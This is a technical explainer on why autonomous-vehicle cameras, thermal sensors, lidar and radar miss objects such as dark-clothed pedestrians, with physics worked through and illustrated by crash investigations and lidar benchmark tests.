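In a perfect camera, a distant point of light would brighten a single pixel. In a real one, some of the light scatters off the lens and the inside of the housing and lands elsewhere. Alam, Kaleem and Kelouwani (2024), in *How to deal with glare for improved perception of Autonomous Vehicles*, describe the spread as

g(r) = p₁δ(r) + p₂ exp(−p₃ r^p₄)

The first term is the sharp point, and the second is a halo that fades with the distance *r* from it. The parameters p₁ to p₄ depend on the camera. The halo can reach from one corner of the image to the opposite corner, so a low sun at the edge of the picture can affect the image of a pedestrian on the other side. Alam and colleagues add that cameras on automated vehicles tend to have simple lenses without anti-glare coatings because of cost and size.

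If glare adds a luminance *G* to both object and background, the difference between them stays the same but the contrast falls to (L_object − L_background) / (L_background + G). Take a pedestrian with a contrast of 0.5 and a detector that needs at least 0.05. Glare twice as bright as the background lowers the contrast to 0.17, and the fog described above lowers it to 0.11. The detector still finds the pedestrian in either case. Glare and fog together lower the contrast to about 0.04, and the detector misses the pedestrian.

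Strong light can also bounce between lens surfaces and form streaks, rings and bright patches, known as lens flare. In example images from *FlareX* (2025), a detector missed bicycles and motorcycles hidden by flare but found them after software removed it. In another example, the detector mistook bicycles for motorcycles. These images were selected, so they show that the failure occurs but not how often. *PaniCar* (2025), a study of flare from the flashing lights of emergency vehicles, notes that earlier work had mostly measured image quality rather than the effect on detectors. According to *LightsOut* (2025), flare-removal software works poorly when the whole image is bright or flare fills much of it. Driving into a low sun can create these conditions.

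The windscreen adds faint reflections of the car's interior to the camera image. *RIDE-Splat* (2026) presents a method for removing them that relies on the reflections staying in roughly the same place in the image while the street moves. It also explains that good measurements are scarce because comparing images with and without reflections takes two drives, and traffic and light never match exactly.

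Water on the windscreen bends light and blurs the camera's view. In 2021 the American Automobile Association (AAA) tested driver assistance while spraying water at the windscreen in front of the camera. AAA's *Rained Out* reports that cars with automatic emergency braking hit a stationary vehicle in 33% of runs at 35 mph, and that cars with lane-keeping left their lane in 69% of runs. At 25 mph, collisions occurred in 17% of runs, according to Michigan Business Network's *Rained Out*, which also reports that a windscreen dirtied with insects, dirt and water made only a minor difference. None of the cars warned the driver that its systems were performing poorly, Autonomous Vehicle International reported in 2022. Unlike rain, the spray left the air ahead clear, so these figures mostly reflect the effect of water on the glass.

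### Very bright and very dark in one image

Each pixel in a sensor collects electrons in proportion to the light it receives, up to a maximum. Dynamic range is the ratio between that maximum and the smallest signal that stands out from the noise. A pixel that holds up to 10,000 electrons and has a noise level of 3 electrons has a range of about 3,300 to 1, or 70 decibels (20 times the base-10 logarithm of the ratio). The brightness of a street with sun glinting off wet asphalt and a dark coat in the shade can span 100,000 to 1, or 100 decibels.

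The camera then has to lose detail in either the dark or the bright areas. A short exposure leaves the coat indistinguishable from noise, while a long one saturates the bright areas, meaning that their pixels fill up and all record the same value. If the pixels fill at 7,000 candelas per square metre, the camera records both a panel at 12,000 and a sky at 8,000 as 7,000, which reduces the contrast between them from 0.5 to zero.

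High-dynamic-range (HDR) sensors reduce this problem, often by merging long and short exposures. *Task-Aware Image Signal Processor for Advanced Visual Perception* (2025) uses driving images from one such sensor, Sony's IMX490. The images have 24 bits per pixel, which allows about 16.8 million brightness levels, compared with 256 in an ordinary 8-bit image.

When an HDR camera merges exposures taken at different moments, a moving pedestrian appears in a slightly different place in each. *Lights, Camera, Attack* (2026) found that pulsed light can also leave glare and dark bands in the merged image. Alam and colleagues warn that the brightness range of some scenes exceeds even what HDR cameras can capture. An HDR sensor also can't remove flare, because the stray light mixes with the image before it reaches the sensor.

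*High Dynamic Range Modulo Imaging for Robust Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (Contreras, Monroy and Bacca, 2025) describes multiple exposures as too slow for real-time driving and proposes a pixel that resets to zero when full. If such a pixel holds 4,096 units and receives 10,000, it resets twice and records 1,808. Software then has to work out the number of resets to recover the original brightness. In the paper's experiments, a detector did about as well on the recovered images as on HDR images, and much better than on saturated ones. But a wrong number of resets would put a false edge in the image.

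### Darkness, noise and blur

At night, even without glare, there may be too little light to distinguish an object from its background. Photons arrive at random, so a pixel's count of *N* electrons typically varies by about √*N*. If one pixel collects 100 electrons from the road and another collects 90 from a person's coat, the difference of 10 is no larger than the random variation. In daylight the same surfaces might give 10,000 and 9,000 electrons, a difference ten times the random variation.

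Small objects disappear first in the dark because they cover fewer pixels. Averaging over an object's pixels reduces the variation by the square root of their number. A pedestrian at 40 metres covers roughly 25 by 85 pixels, so averaging reduces the variation about 46-fold. The 0.2-metre object at 100 metres covers 16 pixels if it is square, which gives only a 4-fold reduction.

*LTV-YOLO* (2026) proposes a detector for young pedestrians in poor visibility. It cites Canadian figures showing that 26% of pedestrian deaths happened at night and 9% involved dark clothing. Like the crash records for dawn and dusk, these percentages alone don't measure the risk.

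A longer exposure collects more light but blurs anything that moves across the image. A pedestrian walking at 1.4 metres per second, 40 metres away, moves only about 2 pixels in a 30-millisecond exposure. If the car is turning at 20 degrees per second, the whole scene shifts by about 21 pixels during the same exposure, nearly the pedestrian's width. A camera that detects pedestrians on a dark, straight street may therefore miss them when the car turns at a junction.

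### LED lamps that flicker

Many LED headlamps, traffic lights and road signs switch on and off too quickly for people to notice, and the share of time they are on sets their brightness. TIER IV's *What is the LED Flicker Mitigation (LFM)?* explains that a camera can't record a traffic light's colour if the light is off for the whole exposure.

Wittpahl, Deegan and colleagues (2021) state in *An analytic-numerical image flicker study to test novel flicker metrics* that the main constraint on these LED lamps is a pulse frequency above 90 hertz. An exposure of at least 11 milliseconds is therefore certain to include a pulse. On a bright day, however, a camera may need an exposure as short as 1 millisecond to avoid saturation. If a 90-hertz lamp is on for 10% of each cycle, that exposure overlaps with a pulse in only about 19% of frames. Sunlight and an LED lamp can together cause a failure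 that neither would cause alone.

Wittpahl and colleagues simulated exposures of 5 and 11 milliseconds with lamps of different frequencies. They counted a lamp as detectable when its contrast with the unlit background, calculated with the same formula as for the coat, was at least 10%. The longer exposure made the lamps detectable more often. In their example, a camera taking 30 frames per second records a 180-hertz lamp as steady but a 180.5-hertz lamp as pulsing once every two seconds, slowly enough to resemble a turn signal. Laboratories such as the one described in Image Engineering's *ADAS Image Quality* now test cameras for flicker using methods from an IEEE standard for automotive image quality.

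### From raw readings to objects

Before a detector receives an image, software usually removes noise, fills in the colours, adjusts the brightness and compresses the result, all to make the image look good to people. *ILLRAW* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) points out that noise removal can also erase fine structures, particularly in dark areas and near overexposed ones. *Dark-ISP* (2025) notes that the processing also reduces the number of brightness levels, so a faint difference between a coat and the road may be lost in rounding.

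One remedy is to give the detector the raw readings. Wang and colleagues built a small module that estimates the brightness of each part of a raw image and weights the colour channels accordingly. They tested it on AODRaw, a collection of 7,785 raw images. The scores below are average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when a detector finds more real objects and reports fewer false ones. Percentages show the loss relative to normal conditions.

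| Condition | Ordinary processed images | Raw images with the module of Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 21.0 | 26.7 |
| Low light | 16.1 (−23%) | 20.9 (−22%) |
| Rain | 15.7 (−25%) | 23.3 (−13%) |
| Fog | 14.4 (−31%) | 18.4 (−31%) |

The module raised every score, but the relative loss in fog and low light hardly changed. The loss shrank in rain, but not with a second detector, which lost 10% with processed images and 12% with the module. Raw data seem to improve detection in general without making it much less sensitive to bad conditions. Some of the losses may come from differences between the scenes, since each condition has its own images. The results list rain and low light separately, so they don't show how a detector performs on a rainy night.

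Using raw readings without the module doesn't reliably improve detection. One detector scored slightly lower on raw readings than on processed images (18.1 against 18.4 overall), while another scored higher (20.5 against 16.6).

Software must also estimate how far away things are. A stereo system compares images from two cameras mounted side by side and calculates distance as *f* × *B* / *m*, where *f* is the focal length in pixels, *B* is the gap between the cameras and *m* is how many pixels a point shifts between the images. With cameras 0.3 metres apart and a focal length of 2,000 pixels, a point 40 metres away shifts by 15 pixels. To measure the shift, the software has to find the same point in both images, which is difficult on a blank white wall or the plain side of a trailer because many shifts fit equally well. The software can match the edges of the surface and fill in the middle,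 but fog, glare or darkness may hide the edges too. Software that uses a single camera doesn't have to match two images. It estimates distance from learned cues such as an object's apparent size, but the estimate can be wrong when the object is unfamiliar.

### Thermal cameras

Thermal cameras record the long-wave infrared radiation that objects emit, so they work without headlights or daylight. A person is often warmer than the street and so stands out, even in a black coat. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, had added thermal cameras to its sensors by 2022, according to Autonomous Vehicle International.

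Thermal cameras can also miss objects that contrast too little with their background. *Contrast-Guided Cross-Modal Distillation for Thermal Object Detection* (2025) notes that detection requires a temperature difference between object and background, and that thermal images lack colour and often have weaker edges. The outer surface of a thick coat is close to air temperature, and asphalt can stay warm well into a summer evening. A cardboard box that has lain on the road for hours may be almost as warm or cold as the road itself.

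Low resolution is another limit of thermal cameras. *Thermal Detection of People with Mobility Restrictions for Barrier Reduction* (2025) gives a maximum of 640 by 480 pixels for consumer infrared cameras, while colour cameras reach 4 megapixels. With a 50-degree field of view, a width of 640 pixels corresponds to a focal length of about 690 pixels, so the 0.2-metre object at 100 metres spans 1.4 pixels instead of 4. Thermal cameras also don't work through a windscreen, so they have to be mounted outside, where the wipers can't clean them.

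Some developers use thermal images only during training. *Stereo LWIR-RGB Automatic Labeling for Low-Light Camera-Based VRU Detection* (2026) describes an earlier detector that was trained on thermal and colour images together and then needed only the colour camera. This training can teach a detector to make better use of faint traces in colour images, but it can't help if the colour camera recorded no trace of a pedestrian.

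### The Williston crash

People often cite a fatal 2016 crash as an example of low contrast. On 7 May, near Williston, Florida, a truck turned left across the path of a Tesla Model S that was using Autopilot, a Level 2 system. The car hit the side of the trailer at 74 mph and passed underneath, and the Tesla's driver died.

On 30 June, Tesla wrote that neither Autopilot nor the driver had noticed "the white side of the tractor-trailer against a brightly lit sky", as Heavy Duty Trucking quoted it. Press reports took the lack of contrast to be the cause. WRAL TechWire, for instance, wrote that the cameras had failed to distinguish the trailer from the sky.

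The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates serious transport accidents in the United States, gave a different account in *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017). It reported that the weather was clear, the sun was high and behind the car, and a witness said glare was not a problem. Investigators recovered images from the car's camera, but none related to the crash, so nobody can measure the trailer's contrast. The NTSB concluded that the system "was not designed to, and did not, identify" a truck crossing the car's path.

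NHTSA's *Automatic vehicle control systems* (2017) explains that automatic braking required the camera and radar to agree. The camera's software recognised vehicles from a large collection of images of their rear ends, so the side of a trailer did not count as a target. The radar looked for vehicles moving in the same direction as the car. In track tests, neither a Tesla nor a comparable Mercedes responded effectively to a vehicle crossing ahead, and none of the manufacturers NHTSA asked had designed their 2016 systems to brake for one.

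Low contrast may still have contributed to the Williston crash. A white panel in direct sun is usually brighter than the blue sky opposite the sun, but both could have saturated the camera's sensor. Even with a perfect image, the car probably would not have braked. The crash is therefore weak evidence that cameras fail in poor visibility, although that is a real problem and NHTSA has since investigated Tesla's later software over it.

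The NTSB found that the probable cause was the truck driver's failure to yield and the car driver's inattention due to overreliance on automation. It added that Autopilot's design had allowed the driver to disengage from driving for long periods. During 37 minutes of Autopilot use, the system had detected hands on the wheel for 25 seconds. NHTSA estimated that the truck should have been visible to the driver for at least seven seconds.

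A similar crash three years later happened without a bright sky. On 1 March 2019, just before dawn twilight in Delray Beach, Florida, a Tesla Model 3 on Autopilot drove under a crossing trailer at 69 mph, killing its driver. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer* (2020), Tesla said that the vision system had not consistently detected and tracked the truck. The system's output never matched the radar data, and the car's automatic braking again required a match.

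## How reflectance makes lidar miss an object

Neither of these Teslas had lidar, which would have measured the distance to the trailer directly. Lidar supplies its own light, so it works at night and doesn't depend on contrast with the sky. But it can detect only surfaces that reflect enough of that light back, so it can usually detect a white trailer but may miss a dark coat.

### How much light comes back

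Most car lidars measure distance by timing the echo of a laser pulse. The timer stops when the receiver's signal rises above a threshold, so an echo that stays below the threshold produces no point. A timing error of one nanosecond shifts the measured distance by 15 centimetres.

Guo (2025), in *Ranging Performance Analysis in Automotive DToF Lidars*, works out the strength of the echo from a matt surface that is wider than the laser beam. In simplified form, the received power is

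P = K × (ρ cos θ / R²) × e^(−2αR)

K combines the laser's power with the size and efficiency of the receiver. R is the distance to the surface, ρ is its reflectance at the laser's wavelength, and θ is the angle between the beam and a line perpendicular to the surface. A surface that faces the lidar has cos θ = 1, and one tilted by 60 degrees returns half as much light. The last factor accounts for light lost in the air, where α is the extinction coefficient. Its exponent contains a 2 because the light travels to the surface and back.

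Received power falls with the square of the distance because the reflected light spreads out on its way back. The outgoing beam is narrow, so all its light lands on the surface at any distance.

In clear air the atmosphere weakens the pulse very little, so the maximum range is proportional to the square root of the reflectance. Suppose a lidar detects a surface with 80% reflectance at up to 250 metres. At 10% reflectance the echo is one-eighth as strong, and the maximum range falls to √(10/80), or about 35%, of that distance, which is 88 metres.

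Fog shortens both ranges. With α = 0.03 per metre, the same fog as in the camera example, the lidar detects the 80% surface at up to about 52 metres and the 10% surface at up to about 33 metres. If a pedestrian is 40 metres away, the lidar detects a dark coat in clear air and a pale coat in fog, but it misses a dark coat in fog.

### Sunlight and the threshold

Lowering the threshold would let through noise as well as weaker echoes. Sunlight reflected off the scene into the receiver makes its signal fluctuate. Guo sets the threshold at five times the typical size (standard deviation) of these fluctuations and defines the maximum range as the distance at which half of the echoes reach this threshold. In Guo's example, the lidar compares its signal with the threshold about 400 times per measurement. At five standard deviations, noise alone triggers a false point in about one measurement in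 9,000, but at three it would do so in about 40%.

The amount of sunlight a lidar receives from a sunlit wall stays the same with distance, because the receiver takes in a larger patch of a wall farther away. The laser echo weakens with distance, so sunlight matters most at long range. Where sunlight is the main source of noise, quadrupling it doubles the fluctuations and cuts the range to about 71% of what it was.

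If noise doesn't depend on the target, as with noise from the electronics, a fall in reflectance from 80% to 10% cuts the lidar's range to 35% of its original value. But a dark coat also reflects less sunlight, which helps a little by reducing noise. If that sunlight were the only source of noise, the range would fall to about 59% instead.

A frequency-modulated continuous-wave (FMCW) lidar steadily changes the frequency of its laser and compares the echo with the outgoing light. Guo notes that background light, such as sunlight, does not affect it. It still relies on light reflected by the object, so a dark coat remains harder to detect than a pale one.

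### Thin objects

The equation changes when an object is narrower than the beam. *A Method for Estimating Object Detection Probability, Lateral Resolution, and Errors* (Cattini, Cassanelli and colleagues, 2023) multiplies the power by the share of the beam that lands on the object. A typical beam might widen by 10 centimetres over 100 metres. At that distance, a bar 2 centimetres thick catches about a fifth of the beam, so its echo is about as weak as one from an object that fills the beam but has a fifth of the bar's reflectance.

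The beam widens with distance, so a smaller share of its light hits the object. The power returned to the sensor therefore falls with the cube of the distance for a long thin object such as a pole, and with the fourth power of the distance for an object smaller than the beam in both directions.

Lidar beams may also miss a thin object, such as an upright bar. Beams 0.2 degrees apart horizontally are 35 centimetres apart at 100 metres. If each beam is 10 centimetres wide, one touches the bar in only about a third of the bar's possible positions. Larger objects get few points too. If the rows of beams are 0.4 degrees apart, a pedestrian 0.5 metres wide and 1.7 metres tall gets about 22 points at 40 metres and 5 at 80. If the pedestrian's coat is dark enough for some of those echoes to fall below the lidar's threshold, the detector may have only two or three points to recognise a person from.

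Manufacturers often call the spacing between beams the "angular resolution", a usage Cattini and colleagues consider improper. When they measured a SICK lidar, it sometimes produced no point for a beam that landed fully on an object, and sometimes produced one for a beam aimed beside it.

### Dark paint and dark cloth

SAE's *Unsettled Topics Concerning Coating Detection by LiDAR in Autonomous Vehicles* (2021) states that dark colours can absorb up to 95% of a lidar's light. In *Analysis of Automotive Lidar Corner Cases Under Adverse Weather Conditions* (2025), Alavi, Illing and colleagues from the University of Bradford and the lidar maker Valeo give reflectances of about 80% for matt white cars and 4% for black ones. They calculated that a Velodyne lidar would detect the white car at up to 240 metres and the black one at up to about 60, compared with 54 if range scales with the square root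 of reflectance.

They also simulated a Valeo lidar with a black or white car 23 metres ahead. In fog with visibility below 140 metres, the lidar received no points from the black car. In snow, it lost the black car at a snowfall rate of 10 millimetres per hour and the white one at 28. Rain made little difference to either. These limits depend heavily on the lidar. By the equation above, a lidar that can detect black cars up to 60 metres away in clear air would lose this one only when visibility dropped to about 70 metres. Alavi and colleagues simulated each kind of weather separately, although they note that the extinction coefficients for fog and drizzle could be added.

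By contrast, a Hyundai road test found that black and white cars returned almost the same number of points out to 100 metres (Park, Cho and colleagues, 2023, *An Automotive LiDAR Performance Test Method in Dynamic Driving Conditions*). This is consistent with the equation, because a lidar reports a point whether an echo is just above the threshold or a hundred times above it. A sensitive lidar can therefore get equal numbers of points from both cars until the black one is almost too far away to detect. Cars also have retroreflective number plates and lamps, which return strong echoes whatever the paint colour. Together, the two studies suggest that black paint is seldom a problem at moderate range in clear air, but leaves much less margin for fog or a dirty sensor.

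An object can return lidar points and still go undetected. In the simulation by Alavi and colleagues, the software found the black car almost every time the car returned points. The white car still returned points at longer distances, but the software often failed to recognise them as a car. A test that counts only points would record those cases as successes.

Clothing has no lamps or number plates to reflect the lidar's light. *Using 3-D LiDAR Data for Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2024) describes an indoor case in which a person wore a high-reflectivity vest over black cotton. Although the person was close to the lidar, only the vest produced points. The paper recommends reflective vests and helmets for people who work near such robots. On a street, a vest would make the wearer much easier to detect, but the detector might have to recognise a person from points on the torso alone.

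Paint makers are working on black paints that reflect near-infrared light. European Coatings describes a two-layer coating that reflects less than 5% of visible light but 67.8% at 905 nanometres and 48.8% at 1,550, up to eight times as much as conventional coatings. An eightfold increase in reflectance would extend lidar's detection range by a factor of about 2.8. Such coatings would take many years to reach most cars on the road, and they wouldn't make pedestrians' clothing more reflective.

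### Mirrors, glass and water

The lidar equation assumes a matt surface. For other surfaces, the total reflectance can be misleading, because the lidar detects only the light that returns to it. *Coherent lidar for ride-hailing autonomous vehicles* (2025) therefore defines reflectance by comparing the light that a surface returns along the incoming beam with what a perfect matt surface would return. With this definition, measurements from a 1,550-nanometre FMCW lidar closely matched the calculated signal at 8 and 15 metres.

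*InvRGB+L* (2025) shows how much the beam's angle matters by comparing lidar returns from a matt wall and a shiny whiteboard. The wall returned an echo of roughly the same strength everywhere, while the whiteboard returned a strong echo only where the beam hit it head-on.

In glossy black paint, the coloured layer absorbs most of the light that enters it, and the clear coat reflects much of the rest away from the lidar unless the panel faces the sensor. This may be why *Improvement of Black Car Paint for Enhanced Visibility to LiDAR Systems* warns that black cars can become invisible to lidar at certain orientations.

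How much light a surface reflects can also depend on the light's polarisation, the direction in which the wave vibrates. *Assessing the Robustness of LiDAR, Radar and Depth Cameras Against Ill-Reflecting Surfaces* (2023) measured a black material that reflected 4.7% of light with one polarisation and 0.3% with the other. Even the white material it tested reflected at most 9.5%.

A mirror can make a lidar detect a phantom object as well as miss a real one. The pulse bounces off the mirror, hits something else and returns by the same path. The lidar calculates position as if the light had travelled in a straight line, so it places the point behind the mirror. *MirrorGuard* (2026) explains that the phantom echo loses strength each time it bounces off the mirror, so its strength is multiplied by the square of the mirror's reflectance. If a polished tanker reflects 90% of the light, the echo keeps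 81% of its strength, and the lidar may report what looks like empty road where the tanker stands.

Clear glass reflects only about 8% of the light that hits it head-on, almost all of it in one direction. A reflection in a window can make the lidar detect a phantom object, but the light has to bounce off the glass on the way out and again on the way back. Two bounces leave about 0.6% of the light, so phantoms in ordinary windows are faint. More often, the pulse passes through the glass and the lidar detects whatever is behind it, so it can easily miss a glass door or the wall of a bus shelter.

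Water on a road reflects much more of a lidar beam than a window does, because the beam hits it at a shallow angle. A lidar 1.8 metres above the road strikes the surface 40 metres ahead at less than 3 degrees. At that angle, a smooth puddle reflects about three quarters of the light onward, and the lidar may get no points from the road there. If the onward light hits a pedestrian and returns the same way, the lidar records a second, upside-down pedestrian below the road surface. Software can discard points below the road, as long as enough road points remain to locate the surface.

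How well lidar detects wet cloth depends on the laser's wavelength. A 1-millimetre layer of water absorbs less than 1% of light at 905 nanometres but well over half at 1,550. Guo notes that developers accept this absorption because eye-safety limits allow more power at 1,550 nanometres. The extra power helps lidar detect a dry, dark coat, but it helps less when the coat is soaked.

### Fog and spray as false objects

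Each droplet reflects a little light, and the droplets nearest the car return the most because the returned light falls with the square of distance. Their combined echo can cross the detection threshold before the pedestrian's echo arrives. A lidar that keeps only the first echo then reports the fog a few metres ahead instead of the pedestrian, and one that keeps only the strongest may do the same if the pedestrian's coat is dark. Spray behind a lorry is denser and has edges, so its points can look like a solid object.

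Many lidars record several echoes per pulse. *A Quantitative Analysis of Point Clouds from Automotive Lidars* (2021), which used a climate chamber with artificial rain and fog, notes that this represents the surroundings more accurately but adds more points from water. The detector then has to separate a pedestrian in a dark coat from the droplets, and a filter that removes weak, scattered points could also remove the points from the coat.

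### How a bright sign hides its neighbours

Retroreflective surfaces cause the opposite problem, an echo that is too strong. Road-sign sheeting can return about 10,000 times as much light to a lidar as a matt surface with 10% reflectance. Some of this light bounces between the lens and the sensor and lands on the wrong pixels, an effect called blooming. If one part in 10,000 of the sign's light reaches the pixel for a child beside the sign, the stray echo is as strong as the child's own echo.

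Stray light from a sign arrives at almost the same time as the sign's own echo, so the false points appear at the sign's distance and make it look like a wall. A child at that distance merges with the wall, and a child at another distance may disappear if the lidar keeps only the strongest echo per pixel. *Ghosts in the Point Clouds* (Gump, Henley and colleagues, 2026) gives two examples: a car that brakes for a phantom wall created by overhead motorway signs, and a child hidden beneath a stop sign.

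Crosstalk can enlarge objects even when there is no sign nearby. Cattini and colleagues use the term for any point that a lidar places outside an object's true outline, which can happen when the beams are wider than the gaps between them. At close range, the SICK lidar detected an object with beams more than two beam spacings away from it. Two objects farther apart than the lidar's stated resolution could therefore merge into one, and a pedestrian beside a parked van might appear to be part of the van.

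Strong echoes also distort distance measurements. Many new lidars use single-photon detectors, which switch off for a brief "dead time" after each detection. When a sign returns a strong echo, the detector responds to the first photons and misses later ones, so the sign appears too close and too dim. *VisionSIM* (2026) recorded this effect and blooming with a stop sign in a laboratory. Its lidar had a dead time of about 11 nanoseconds, long enough for one pixel to miss a surface up to 1.65 metres behind the first.

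### Eight lidars and a target the size of a child

In April 2022, SPIE, the international society for optics and photonics, and researchers at Michigan Technological University began testing how much a dark surface and a bright object next to it affect lidar outdoors. They compared eight car lidars with advertised ranges of 100 to 200 metres in a field in Kissimmee, Florida.

The 20 targets were flat, matt aluminium panels with a reflectance of 10%, placed 5 to 200 metres away. SPIE's *Toward standard tests for automotive lidar systems* gives their size as 80 by 15 centimetres. Bos (2023) explains in *Can you see me?* that they represent the smallest cross-section of a child just learning to walk. Each lidar recorded 100 scans of the targets alone and another 100 with retroreflective road signs, barriers and cones beside them. A survey-grade lidar supplied the true distances.

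| Lidar | Farthest target detected, alone | Farthest target detected, beside reflective objects |
|---|---|---|
| A | 30 m | 30 m |
| B | 120 m | 120 m, but not at 80 or 100 m |
| C | 50 m | 45 m |
| D | 40 m | 30 m |
| E | 40 m | 25 m |
| F | 50 m | 45 m |
| G | 25 m | 25 m |
| H | 90 m | 45 m |

Only two lidars detected anything beyond 50 metres. Reflectance could explain much of the difference between these results and the advertised ranges. If the manufacturers measured their ranges on 80% reflective surfaces, the square-root rule predicts 35 to 71 metres for a 10% reflective target. But data sheets often omit the reflectance. The targets were also narrow. At 50 metres, a 15-centimetre panel spans only 0.17 degrees, which may be less than the angle between two beams. The test therefore can't show whether an undetected panel returned too weak an echo or fell between the beams.

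The scoring was also lenient, counting a target as detected if it received at least 20 points in 100 scans, an average of one point every five scans. A detector would probably need far more points to recognise a child.

The reflective objects shortened the range of five lidars and left gaps in the coverage of a sixth. They reduced the number of points on the targets by 24% across all lidars and distances, and increased the average distance error by 65%, from 2.9 to 4.8 centimetres. Bos writes that the objects reduced the likelihood of detection "to between 24 percent and 65 percent", but the measured results don't support this, because neither figure is a probability of detection.

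For a car that has to brake for a child, the loss of range matters much more than an extra error of 2 centimetres. Lidar H's range fell from 90 metres to 45, and a car at 50 km/h covers the lost 45 metres in 3.2 seconds.

The cause may be blooming or automatic gain control, which reduces a lidar's power or sensitivity after a strong echo. The researchers also could not rule out the sun's position or a gust of wind, because the effect was strongest on one side of the field and they had not yet estimated how repeatable the test was. The results are good evidence that bright objects can hide a dark target nearby, but one day of testing with eight lidars is too little to establish how often this happens.

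### Later tests and newer lidars

In a second round of tests on nine lidar models, signs again made nearby dark targets hard to detect. The researchers used larger targets at long range, which should make them less likely to fall between beams. They also tried artificial fog made from water and glycol. Over distances that matter to cars, it weakened the laser about as much as natural fog. It also sent back a noticeable amount of light, an effect that simulations often leave out.

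Bos planned to add simulated rain and fog in 2024. In *An Article from Dr Paul McManamon about his work on auto-lidar testing*, McManamon expected the data to feed into an SAE standard. An ISO draft for testing car lidars also includes blooming and false points.

Newer hardware may make blooming worse. Gump and colleagues explain that older spinning lidars, such as the Velodyne HDL-64E, divided their detectors into groups with separate optics and switched on only one detector per group at a time. New solid-state lidars have a dense grid of pixels behind one shared lens, like a camera. They are smaller and cheaper, but light from a sign can spread across much of the grid. The best-known public driving datasets come from older designs and contain little blooming, so an object-detection model trained on them has had few training examples of it.

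Gump and colleagues propose a correction that needs no training data. They shone an infrared torch at 49 points in a lidar's view and measured how the light spread across the sensor. Their software uses these measurements to predict the stray light at each pixel and gives little weight to echoes no stronger than the prediction. In one test they placed a black mannequin, standing in for a child crossing the road, at the same distance as a stop sign and a reflective traffic drum. The software suppressed most of the false points and kept the mannequin.

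They have not yet tested it outdoors, where sunlight adds noise. They also warn that dust, condensation or scratches could change how light spreads and make the map inaccurate. Dirt also weakens the echo. In *Safety Implications of Potential Advanced Driver Assistance Systems Sensor Degradation*, Stowe, Alcazar and colleagues (2025) found that road grime significantly reduced sensors' range and the number of points they returned. A dirty cover could therefore weaken a dark coat's echo while making the glare from a nearby sign harder to remove.

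Bos argues that the benchmark's findings are "not really" a concern, because engineers combine several kinds of sensor and have probably done their own tests of the lidars they buy. Those tests offer little reassurance to anyone outside the company, since Bos himself says that most such results stay private. Combining sensors helps only if another sensor detects the child when the lidar does not. At dusk, a dark coat may also reflect too little light for the camera, so the car has to rely on radar.

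## What radar misses, and when several sensors fail together

A dark coat and a dark street make little difference to radar. It sends out its own radio waves, and the sun and street lamps emit almost nothing at its frequency. Dry cloth lets most of these waves through whatever its colour, and the skin underneath, which contains a lot of water, reflects roughly a third of them.

Fog barely affects radar either, because fog droplets are hundreds of times smaller than radar's 4-millimetre wavelength. Raindrops are closer to the wavelength in size, so rain falling at 25 millimetres per hour removes about 40% of the power of an echo from 100 metres away. A film of water over the radar can remove more. *4D Radar Perception Algorithms for Autonomous Driving* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes radar as often more resilient than cameras or lidar in bad weather, but not immune to it.

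### Weak echoes and the fourth power of distance

The power that a radar receives from an object is

P = P_t G² λ² σ / ((4π)³ R⁴)

P_t is the transmitted power, G describes how tightly the antenna concentrates it, λ is the wavelength, σ is the object's radar cross-section and R is its distance. A radar beam is usually much wider than the object, so the waves spread out on the way there and on the way back. Their intensity falls as 1/R² each way, so the received power falls as 1/R⁴.

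The maximum range is therefore proportional to the fourth root of the cross-section. An object with 1% of a car's cross-section has a range of 0.01^(1/4), or about 32% of the car's. If the radar detects the car at 200 metres, it detects the other object at about 63 metres. Lidar range falls more steeply with reflectivity. If two surfaces both fill the beam and one reflects 1% as much light as the other, its range is only 10% as long.

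The rear of a car often has a radar cross-section of around 10 square metres, and an adult has one between 0.1 and 1. Metal reflects nearly all the radar waves that hit it, while dry wood and common plastics reflect only 3 or 4% head-on and let much of the rest through. Carmakers can therefore hide radars behind plastic bumpers, but a wooden pallet or an empty plastic crate in the road may reflect very little back to the sensor.

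An object's shape can affect its radar return more than its material does. In theory, a flat metal plate 30 centimetres across has a radar cross-section of about 6,700 square metres when it faces the radar exactly. If the plate tilts by a few degrees, it reflects nearly all of the energy away from the radar.

*Assessing the Robustness of LiDAR, Radar and Depth Cameras Against Ill-Reflecting Surfaces* tested three sensors on black and white plastic tubes, and colour affected the lidar's range far more than that of the other two. The lidar measured distances to the white tubes out to 10 metres, its rated limit, but to the black ones only out to 3. The radar reached 7 metres with white and 7.5 with black, although it gave more false readings close to the black tubes. The depth camera reached 6 metres with both. These were small sensors for robots, so only the contrast between them applies to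 cars.

### Merged objects and ghosts

Radar measures distance well, often to within 4 to 10 centimetres, but direction poorly. It has no lens and works out direction by comparing the signals at a row of antennas. According to *3D Object Reconstruction with mmWave Radars* (2025), N antennas spaced half a wavelength apart can separate objects straight ahead if the angle between them is at least about 2/N radians. With eight antennas, that is 14 degrees, or 10 metres at a distance of 40 metres. With 86 antennas, it is 1.3 degrees, or about 0.9 metres at the same distance.

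A pedestrian beside a parked van can fall within the same patch as the van, whose echo may be 100 times stronger. The usual detection method compares each patch with its surroundings and discards weak echoes, so a strong echo nearby can leave the pedestrian's below the threshold. Wu and colleagues point out that a trained detector working from the remaining points never receives the discarded ones. *Von Mises Based Uncertainty Quantification for Closely Spaced Automotive Radar Targets* (2026) notes that a detection also doesn't show whether it came from one object or several close together.

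Radar also produces phantom objects when an echo reaches it indirectly by bouncing off a reflecting surface, as lidar does near a mirror. Many more surfaces act as mirrors for radar than for lidar, including guardrails, smooth walls and the sides of buses. *Target Induced Angle Grid Regularized Estimation for Ghost Identification in Automotive Radar* (2026) includes a scenario in which three real objects each have two ghosts, so six of the nine apparent objects don't exist. *Radar-Based NLoS Pedestrian Localization for Darting-Out Scenarios Near Parked Vehicles* (2025) instead uses indirect echoes to locate pedestrians hidden behind parked cars.

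### Why a crossing pedestrian can look stationary

Roads are full of stationary things that reflect radar strongly, such as manhole covers, guardrails and bridges. At a distance of 100 metres, a sign 5 metres above a stopped car is 2.9 degrees away from it, too close for a radar with coarse vertical resolution to separate the two. Developers often ignore stationary returns so that the car doesn't brake for signs. *SAFERad* (2025) describes this filter, and its version removes any point moving slower than 0.5 metres per second after correction for the car's motion. Another common filter removes points with a low radar cross-section.

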